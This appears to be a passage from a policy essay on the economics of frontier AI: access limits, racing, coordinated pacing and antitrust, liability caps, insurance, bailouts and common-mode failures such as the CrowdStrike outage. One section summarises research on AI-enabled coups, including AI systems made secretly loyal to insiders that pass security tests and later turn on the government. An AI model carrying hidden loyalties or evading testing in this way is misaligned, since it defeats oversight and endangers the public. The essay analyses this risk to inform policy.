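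A regulator could ask developers for the test scores of their best internal and best public models. Comparing the scores would show the size of the gap without requiring developers to release anything dangerous.

### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, a September 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti accuses would-be regulators, including AI executives, of trying to keep AI "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly". Petti argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would stop the public from understanding how advanced AI is and from building tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

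Petti also thinks that fear of superintelligence rests on doubtful assumptions. If so, limits on access have drawbacks and few benefits, and the decision is easy. But the argument about monopoly doesn't depend on this premise. Someone who takes the danger seriously has, if anything, more reason to worry about who controls such a powerful technology.

Another objection is that the industry shouldn't police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in slowing everybody down at once. But Karpf doesn't conclude that regulation is a mistake, and calls the unregulated race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

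A limit on access deserves more suspicion when the company behind it benefits. When Anthropic withholds a model from most customers, it gives up sales and leaves room for competitors, so the decision is weak evidence that it is trying to entrench itself. A company stands to gain if it lobbies for a rule its rivals can't afford to follow, or stops customers from using its model to build competing ones. For this reason, Anthropic's restriction on AI research deserves more suspicion than its restriction on hacking, even if the company sincerely thought both were necessary.

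Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, want to close the access gap by publishing the models. The main objection is that a developer can't take back a published model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, makes this argument and adds that malicious users can strip out the model's safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or repair it.

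Suppose a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month if its developer hosts it, and 1.5 if the developer publishes it. If the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, it also causes 20 units of harm a month, and the developer discovers this after six months. The developer then shuts down the hosted model, but a published one stays in use for two years in total.

| | Net benefit if harmless | Net benefit if dangerous | Average at a 10% chance of danger | Average at a 2% chance |
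|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 24 | −114 | 10.2 | 21.2 |
| Published | 36 | −444 | −12.0 | 26.4 |

On these figures, publishing is better if the chance of danger is below about 3.5 percent. This supports open release for most models and caution for the few that might greatly help an attacker. The figures leave out the value of preventing concentration, which would raise the threshold, and the damage after two years, which would lower it.

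In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues accepted that developers can't recall a published model. But they argued that critics should count only the *marginal* risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools, and found too little research to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. Models have become far more capable since then, especially at hacking, so the marginal risk of publishing the best ones has probably risen. Marginal risk is still the right measure, because if an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding another protects hardly anyone and preserves an advantage for its owner.

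### Would fewer developers race less?

Concentration can also reduce risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety makes disaster less likely. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

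A much simpler model shows why. Suppose *N* equal companies each divide a fixed budget. A company's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the fraction of its budget that it spends on safety. Only a winner with safe AGI gets the prize. If one company spends a fraction *x* of its budget on speed and each rival spends *y*, its expected prize is proportional to:

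x(1 − x) / (x + (N − 1)y)

When every company makes its best choice, they all spend the same fraction on speed:

x = (N − 1) / (2N − 1)

In this example that fraction is also the chance of disaster.

| Number of companies | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 20 | 49% |

In the example, the monopolist takes no risk because nobody can overtake it and it does not mind waiting for its revenue. A real monopolist would want that revenue sooner and would take some risk to get it.

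Merging five companies into three lowers the risk by only 4 percentage points, while merging two into one lowers it by 33. Gan's model of the race has a broadly similar pattern. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three companies, which implies 81 percent with four or five and 53 percent with two. Both examples suggest that consolidation reduces racing most when it leaves only one or two companies, which is also when abuse of their power would be hardest to resist.

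Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of companies, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on which side of this cutoff the industry is on. When there are few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers spend part of them on safety, so a cap on chips could backfire. The researchers suggest that governments might reduce the number of competitors and give each one more support, or fund a cautious public project that would encourage private developers to slow down.

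Greater openness might also slow the race without reducing the number of developers. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings about capability immediately, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent, the same as under a common rule on speed. Gan warns that in practice companies publish after a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model doesn't cover the risk that published findings could help people who want to misuse AI.

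Nobody has tested either prediction on actual AI companies. The number of developers has changed along with their funding, their chips and their models' abilities, so counting companies before and after a merger would not be enough to test either one.

### Agreements to slow down together

If competition causes the race, the companies could agree to slow down and remain separate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories say each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. By Gan's figures, if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter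 of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
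3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation in November, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Pacing could either reduce concentration or preserve it. If a limit binds only the most advanced developers, smaller ones can catch up, and the access gap stops growing. If the limit also makes catching up harder, the leaders keep their positions with less effort. One advantage of coordinated pacing, according to Amodei, is that developers could take more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies may need that assurance before they agree, but cartels offer their members the same protection from competition.

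Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. If two AI companies agree to delay better models by six months, each can keep charging full price for its old one. Customers will pay more even if the companies sincerely want time for safety research. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

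Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed an exemption that would let companies jointly delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they did so only to reduce listed security risks (U.S. Senate, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). The bill was introduced in the Senate on 23 July (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Senator Schiff's office (2026) says the exemption would cover agreements made through industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

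The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but would not need its approval. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The bill's exemption would not protect them from an injunction if the Attorney General showed that their agreement was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall.

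That test is a good idea, but it doesn't list a few companies gaining too much power as a risk. The risks it lists include theft of AI by hostile countries, help with weapons, damage to infrastructure and loss of control. An agreement could therefore pass the test while shutting out every smaller competitor. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies to information sharing but not to joint delays, where the main protection is the requirement that safety be the only real purpose.

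The Justice Department would also have to keep the companies' notices from the public. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but customers and small developers could not challenge a deal they had never heard of. Publishing the names of the companies and the length of the delay would solve much of this problem.

### What could a small group do with exclusive AI?

Concentration of AI capability has worse dangers than high prices and slow competitors. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

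Their argument starts from the fact that coups have always needed many helpers. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order, leak a plan or simply stay at home. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection, and Davidson and colleagues describe how that might happen:

- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- The leaders of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government.
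- A few insiders gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning, and build up their power until they can take over.

Limits on access affect the last of these most directly. If many organisations have comparable AI, they can use it to detect and resist a group that is trying to take control, which they can't do if only that group has it. How long that group stays ahead also matters, because a plan that needs a year of exclusive access is far harder to carry out if rivals catch up in two months.

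This argument is about future systems, and no such coup has occurred. A coup would require abilities beyond those companies have shown in public, although recent advances in hacking and mathematics make it less remote than it was in 2025. Its probability is hard to estimate, but the possible loss is so large that a regulator would be making a serious mistake by leaving it out of a risk comparison.

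Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their systems with several groups, enforce rules against misuse and check models for secret loyalties, but they don't recommend publishing everything. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Releasing Mythos 5 to a range of defenders fits this advice better than keeping it inside Anthropic would have, although the company still chose who took part.

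Nobody outside a company can use its internal-only models for defence, and outsiders may not know what those models can do. The evaluators Amodei proposes could help outsiders find out. They would need to see how managers use a model as well as how engineers train it, because a model that is safe in every technical sense could still carry out a harmful order from the person in charge.

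## Do liability limits, insurance and rescues make AI developers less careful?

Outsiders rarely know how carefully a company tested an AI model, but they often share the loss if it tested badly. An insurer may pay for some of the damage, a legal limit on liability may leave victims with some of it, and a government may use public money to keep the company in business. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. It requires both a shared loss and outsiders who can't see how careful the company is, since an insurer that could see every skipped test would charge for it or refuse to pay.

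Risk compensation can look like moral hazard, but it is a response to something that reduces the harm itself, as a seat belt does for a driver in a crash. Car insurance only makes someone else pay for the damage. Limiting an AI developer's liability likewise does not make its models safer, so if the developer becomes less careful, no technical improvement offsets the extra danger. The benefit has to come from elsewhere, such as useful products that companies would otherwise have been afraid to sell.

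### When is testing worth the money?

Suppose safety tests cost a developer 10 and cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 2 percent. The accident would cause a loss of 500, so testing lowers the expected loss from 25 to 10. A developer that has to pay for all the damage saves 15 by spending 10, so it tests. If the law caps its liability at 200, testing lowers its expected payment only from 10 to 4. The developer would save 6, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them. If the cap protects only developers that test, the developer tests, because doing so lowers its expected payment from 25 to 4.

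| Rule | Total cost if it tests | Total cost if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 20 | 25 | Tests |
| Liability capped at 200 | 14 | 10 | Doesn't test |
| Cap only for those who test | 14 | 25 | Tests |

Under the unconditional cap, the developer spends 10 less on tests, but expected harm rises by 15. The conditional cap avoids this and still limits what a careful developer can lose.

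Even without a legal cap on liability, a company's assets limit how much it can pay in damages. If everything it owns is worth 200, no court can collect 500 from it. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), this matters for companies with large assets only in a catastrophe.

A conditional cap works only if someone can tell real tests from sham ones. Suppose a sham test costs 2 and leaves the chance of an accident at 5 percent. If nobody notices, the developer's total cost is 12, compared with 14 for real tests. Real tests cost less only if the chance that a court detects the sham and removes the cap is above about 13 percent.

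The cap also discourages care beyond what the rule demands. Suppose further tests cost 5 and cut the chance of an accident from 2 to 0.5 percent. A fully liable developer would run them because they would save it 7.5 in expected damages, but with the cap they would save it only 3, which is less than they cost.

### Safe harbours and liability shields

A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that limits liability for those who meet stated conditions. American legislators proposed several for AI in 2025 and 2026, while others tried to make developers easier to sue.

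| Measure | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Gives a company a defence against state penalties if it finds its own violation, for example by testing | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | In its original version, gave developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their AI | Proposed in 2025 |
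| Federal RISE Act | Protects developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if they publish details of the model | Proposed in June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects developers from liability for the worst disasters if they publish safety reports and were not reckless | Proposed in 2026 |
| Federal CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft of October 2026 |
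| Senate negotiators' draft | Gives AI companies a duty of care and overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

The federal proposals have moved slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

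The Texas law creates little moral hazard. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the defence doesn't stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary lawsuit. A company also has to look for its own violations to use the defence.

The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, had a much weaker condition. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published its reports would have paid nothing for such a disaster unless it had acted recklessly or on purpose. Publishing reports is easy, and a careless developer can do it as easily as a careful one. A court might well call it reckless to skip testing, so the shield would mostly have protected developers that tested somewhat less than they should. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes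 a federal proposal with a similar threshold, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but that threshold determines when the government may act.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would push developers to take more care, but it is still a draft. Wu (2026) reported on the proposal on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

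The Senate negotiators' draft is harder to judge. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combines a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. Under a duty of care, a developer typically pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. If courts considered the tests in the example reasonable precautions, the developer would test, because testing would cost 10 and skipping the tests would cost an expected 25. But the draft would also override state AI laws. If that stopped victims from suing under state law, it could remove more liability than the new duty added.

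### Has official approval replaced care?

Once a certificate or a published safety framework brings legal protection, managers have a reason to spend money on getting the document rather than on reducing the danger. The standard behind the document may also be out of date. A developer that discovers a new kind of failure would be wise to test for it, but the test adds nothing to its legal protection if the certificate doesn't require it.

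No study has measured whether liability limits, insurance or rescues make AI developers less careful. Most of the proposed protections aren't in force, and companies had other reasons to publish safety frameworks, including California's transparency law. The claim that these frameworks make developers less careful is therefore a prediction.

There is some evidence for this in other industries. Trout cites research that found insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mainly coached them to avoid lawsuits, not to improve the workplace. Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about clients' security failures, which reduced liability but raised the risk of harm. These cases involve insurance rather than official approval, but they show that companies will reduce their liability without reducing harm when that is cheaper.

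In 1994 Congress freed the makers of small aircraft from most liability once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that planes were less likely to have an accident after reaching that age. Pilots and owners seem to have taken more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

This is good evidence that a liability shield can make a product's users more careful. It doesn't show how a shield affects the manufacturer's care, because the planes in the study had left the factory 18 years earlier, whereas an AI developer can change its models every month. Users also can't make up for a developer's carelessness if the victims never used the product, as in a large cyberattack.

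### How insurers can make companies more careful

Insurance that covers every loss for a fixed premium weakens a developer's incentive to be careful even more than the cap in the example, because testing then saves the developer no money. Insurers have several ways of dealing with this.

One is a *deductible*, the part of each loss that the policyholder still pays. In the example, it would have to be above 333 to make the tests worthwhile, because testing reduces the chance of paying by only three percentage points. At that level, the developer would bear two-thirds of the loss and have little insurance. Deductibles are therefore better suited to small, frequent losses than to catastrophes.

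Inspection works better here, if the insurer can judge what it sees. The insurer expects to pay 25 for an untested model and 10 for a tested one, so it can offer a discount of up to 15, which covers the cost of the tests and leaves 5 for the inspection. An insurer can also use *experience rating*, charging more to customers with a bad record. But when disasters are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of care. At a 5 percent chance of an accident per year, a careless developer would still have a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one.

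Most of the measured evidence comes from outside the technology industry:

- **Insurance alone:** Alma Cohen, whose seat-belt research found little risk compensation, did find moral hazard in car insurance. In a 2004 study with Rajeev Dehejia, more insurance led to more road deaths.
- **Deductibles:** In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, American families who had to pay part of their medical bills used less care than families who paid nothing.
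- **Inspection:** Trout reports a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They became 30 percent safer.
- **Experience rating:** Georges Dionne and colleagues found in 2011 that traffic violations in Quebec fell by 15 percent after the public insurer began to base premiums on them.

These results don't apply equally well to AI. The RAND experiment measured how often people went to the doctor, which they do far more often than a developer faces a disaster. The monitored drivers were volunteers who were already safer than average, so careless drivers might have responded differently.

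The closest comparison is probably leaking fuel tanks. Petrol stations store fuel underground, where few people will notice if the owner neglects an ageing tank. Many American states set up funds that paid for cleaning up leaks but didn't charge more for riskier tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that replacing a state fund with private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Private insurers charged more for old tanks, so owners closed or replaced them sooner.

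Trout uses evidence of this kind to answer the simple version of the moral hazard argument. Insurance lowers total harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness it causes, which can happen only if companies were already taking too little care. Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care because they are racing each other, may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and often have overconfident founders. The argument is plausible, but Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance (it did not fund the research) and accepts that few studies are strong enough to show how much insurance usually changes behaviour.

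### Insurers are backing away from AI

The insurance market is not yet doing what Trout hopes. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that let insurers refuse claims arising from generative AI. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" under a business's general liability policy. The others apply only to particular kinds of injury or to products and completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. It may not be clear how many will add them to policies until customers renew.

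Excluding AI from an insurance policy removes moral hazard, since the business bears its own losses. But it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect how the business uses AI, and does little to make a company careful if a loss would bankrupt it anyway. Unclear wording makes it hard for a business to decide how much to spend on safety, since it may not know whether it is insured. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new clauses cover.

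Trout lists insurers that have begun to cover AI, including start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo and the established companies Chubb and Munich Re. As of late 2025, their AI policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurers will eventually tie premiums to specific safety practices, as cyber insurers did. Cyber insurers' use of lawyers to hide bad news is a reason to be cautious about that model.

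The largest developers already bear many of their own losses. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic has also promised to cover some customers' losses without an upper limit. This gives Anthropic more reason to be careful, but may give those customers less.

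### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could cover at about $20 billion. Several researchers want the government to insure AI disasters beyond what the market can bear, and their usual model is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 helped to create an American nuclear industry that private insurers would not have covered alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its present form:

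1. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident.
2. The nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion.
3. The government is responsible for the rest, although the law leaves Congress to decide how to pay.

The strongest argument for a similar scheme is that it would compensate victims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that only governments can reliably compensate everyone if claims exceed what private companies can pay. If the scheme is agreed in advance, the government can also ask for security rules, transparency or premiums in return. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort.

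Whether state cover makes a developer less careful depends on how the state charges for it. In the testing example, suppose the developer covers the first 200 of a loss and the state covers the other 300 for free. The developer has the same incentives as under the unconditional cap, so it doesn't test. But the state expects to pay 15 if the developer doesn't test and 6 if it does. If the state charges those amounts as premiums, testing saves the developer 9 in premiums and 6 in its own losses, the same total of 15 that it would save under full liability. The fuel-tank study suggests that governments don't always charge this way, perhaps because higher premiums for the riskiest owners are unpopular.

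Copying the second layer would be expensive for AI companies. American nuclear operators spread the cost over more than 90 reactors, but five frontier developers sharing $13 billion would owe $2.6 billion each. A bill that size would give each developer a strong interest in its rivals' safety. It would also make it harder for new companies to compete, as the fixed costs of other safety rules do.

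Supporters describe the nuclear scheme as a success, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that it has earned the government a modest profit. This is limited evidence, because no American accident has been expensive enough to reach the second layer, so nobody has seen how the scheme would handle a catastrophe.

Insurance also didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its operator already had liability insurance. Plant owners set up a joint safety institute and a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, only after the accident. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) regards this as an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, and would like frontier developers to form a mutual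 before they have a comparable accident. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety came from insurance, because federal regulators could also take away a plant's licence. Trout accepts that insurers can't fully replace regulators.

Developers probably won't buy this kind of insurance voluntarily, because a company that can't pay for a catastrophe gains little by insuring against one. Trout therefore favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, and would not let a developer meet it through an insurer that it alone owns. Some empirical evidence supports requirements of this kind. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that small oil and gas producers in Texas did less environmental damage after the state made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy.

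### Why companies may gamble together

A government may also rescue developers after the damage is done, and the hope of this can make them less careful even if no law promises it. Unlike an ordinary insurance payout, a rescue is more likely when many companies are failing at once, because governments find it much harder to let a whole industry fail than a single company.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) showed how the prospect of a rescue encourages banks to take the same risks at the same time. Its main example is *maturity mismatch*, which means paying for long-term investments with loans that soon fall due. The authorities can let a few such banks fail, but if nearly all banks do this, the authorities have little choice but to step in, often with help such as low interest rates that reaches everyone. Each bank therefore has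 more reason to take the risk when the others do. Farhi and Tirole note that before the 2008 crisis, large banks had promised to support investment vehicles whose own loans lasted less than a month on average.

Suppose each of two AI companies can earn an extra 10 by building data centres with short-term loans, but has a 10 percent chance of losing 150. The expected loss of 15 is more than the gain, so neither company would do it alone. Suppose also that the government covers 80 percent of the losses if both companies are in trouble, and nothing if only one is.

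| The other company's choice | Expected loss from borrowing | Worth borrowing for a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't borrow | 15 | No |
| Borrows, with unrelated risks | 13.8 | No |
| Borrows, with the same risks | 3 | Yes |

The companies gain from borrowing only if they would fail together, so a rescue meant to contain a crisis can make one more likely. The Federal Reserve's penalty price in 1999 partly guarded against this because firms had to pay for help, but investors who believed in a "Greenspan put" expected free help.

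Bank data support the broader claim that expecting a rescue increases risk-taking. Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter compared German banks in regions where politics made rescues more or less likely. In their 2012 study, a large increase in how likely a bank was to expect a rescue raised its probability of serious distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

### Would governments rescue an AI company?

The argument over AI rescues began in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the company's data centre debt. Within hours, Friar withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because other companies could replace any that failed.

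Critics were not reassured. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign page by The People United, points out that OpenAI also asked the White House for tax credits and loans, and later proposed giving the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. Subsidies for new factories or data centres don't commit the government to covering losses. A stake would be more worrying, because the government would lose money if the company failed.

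The dispute grew in November 2026 as investors became nervous about AI shares. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Schiff (2026) warned that companies were borrowing through opaque arrangements from a shrinking group of lenders, and might be assuming that taxpayers would rescue them as they did banks in 2008. Schiff wants Congress to rule out a bailout. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, asks Democrats to do the same. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist companies' demands.

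All three are right that the time to remove hopes of a rescue is before a crisis. But a promise not to rescue companies is less useful than it looks, because lenders know a later Congress can break it. Sacks's point that others would take a failed company's place is reassuring if only one fails, but not if several fail together because they depend on the same lenders. Investors would more readily believe that the government would refuse a rescue if the economy could withstand the failure.

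It is unclear whether anyone is counting on a rescue. Schiff says only that investors may be. Heavy borrowing doesn't prove it, because people who expect AI to be hugely profitable would borrow heavily too. Interest rates would be better evidence. If lenders charged the largest AI companies less than their finances justified, and charged more after a believable refusal to rescue those companies, that would suggest the lenders had expected a rescue.

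A company that expects help if AI shares crash may borrow too much, but that gives it no direct reason to skip safety tests. It would have a reason to skip them if it expected the government to pay for the damage its models caused. Trout thinks such help is increasingly likely as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. It could take the form of a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims or generous contracts.

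Past disasters suggest that companies shouldn't rely on a government rescue. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the companies responsible depended on the government's emergency response, but Trout, who looked at the case briefly, found that they received little lasting charity. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry faced stricter rules and public hostility. An AI developer that expects similar treatment after a disaster has a good reason to test its models, even if its lenders expect a bailout.

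## Can a shared safeguard make many AI systems fail together?

AI systems that rely on the same safeguard can fail at the same time, just as companies that take the same financial risk can. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Suppose ten AI systems each have their own filter against attacks, and each filter misses 1 percent of them. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that an attack gets past all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten systems switch to the same better filter, which misses only 0.5 percent of attacks, that chance rises to 0.5 percent, because any attack the filter misses gets past every system.

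| | Ten separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems breached per attack | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one system fails | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% |

The shared filter halves the average number of breaches, but every breach now hits all ten systems. On these figures, the shared filter is worse if the failure of all ten does more than 20 times as much harm as the failure of one. That could easily happen. For example, ambulances can go to another hospital when one hospital's systems fail, but not when every hospital has the same problem.

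In practice, the chance of ten separate filters failing together would never be as low as 10⁻²⁰. If just 1 percent of each filter's misses came from a flaw they all shared, that chance would be about one in 10,000.

### Why backups fail together

Aircraft designers rely heavily on backups, and they have often overestimated how independent those backups are. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines had flown into the same cloud of volcanic ash. (They restarted once the aircraft had glided out of it.)

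On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer shut down because a number was too large for it to handle. Its backup was identical, so it shut down too. In another case, all three engines of a Lockheed airliner failed because the same mechanics had left the same seals out of each.

Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by building them differently, such as by having separate teams write the software. Experiments suggest that this helps, but less than full independence would. Teams with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs, and they often share assumptions about what the system will face. Downer points out that engines built to survive a four-pound bird will all struggle with a 20-pound swan, however much their designs differ.

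### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Falcon monitors computers for signs of an intrusion. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The Hacker News (2024) adds that CrowdStrike had recently introduced a type of detection rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data.

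The fault got through in three steps:

1. The new type of rule had 21 inputs, but the part of Falcon that applied the rules received only 20.
2. An automated checker, which had a bug of its own, approved the update. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company also relied on tests from March, and that earlier updates of this type had caused no trouble.
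3. On customers' computers, Falcon looked for the missing input, read memory it should not have read, and crashed Windows.

Two features that make Falcon effective also made the fault much more damaging. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor malicious programs, but a crash there brings down the whole computer. CrowdStrike also sent this kind of update to all its customers at once so they could quickly recognise new attacks.

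The company released a corrected version 78 minutes later, but computers that kept crashing on startup could not download it, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July about 99 percent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so organisations with a mixture of systems still had some working computers.

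Afterwards, CrowdStrike added more tests, began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. SecurityWeek reports that the company also promised to work with Microsoft on more reliable access to the kernel. If the faulty update had gone to 1 percent of the affected computers first, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release delays protection for most customers, which matters if an attack is already spreading.

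None of this shows that customers would have been better off without Falcon. To say that using it backfired, we would need to know how many intrusions it had prevented and how many of those would have done serious damage.

### Can an extra safeguard make a system more dangerous?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), he argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can stop it. Safety devices add parts and connections, so they can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for instance, tests of a new safety system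 helped cause the meltdown.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an even more direct example. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor did not run again until 1970.

Downer uses a simple example to show how a backup can increase risk even when it works. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 percent. With four, it is 3.9 percent, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with far smaller probabilities,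 to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

Backups can also make people overconfident. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA knew that the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were unreliable. NASA kept flying shuttles partly because each joint had a second seal behind the first.

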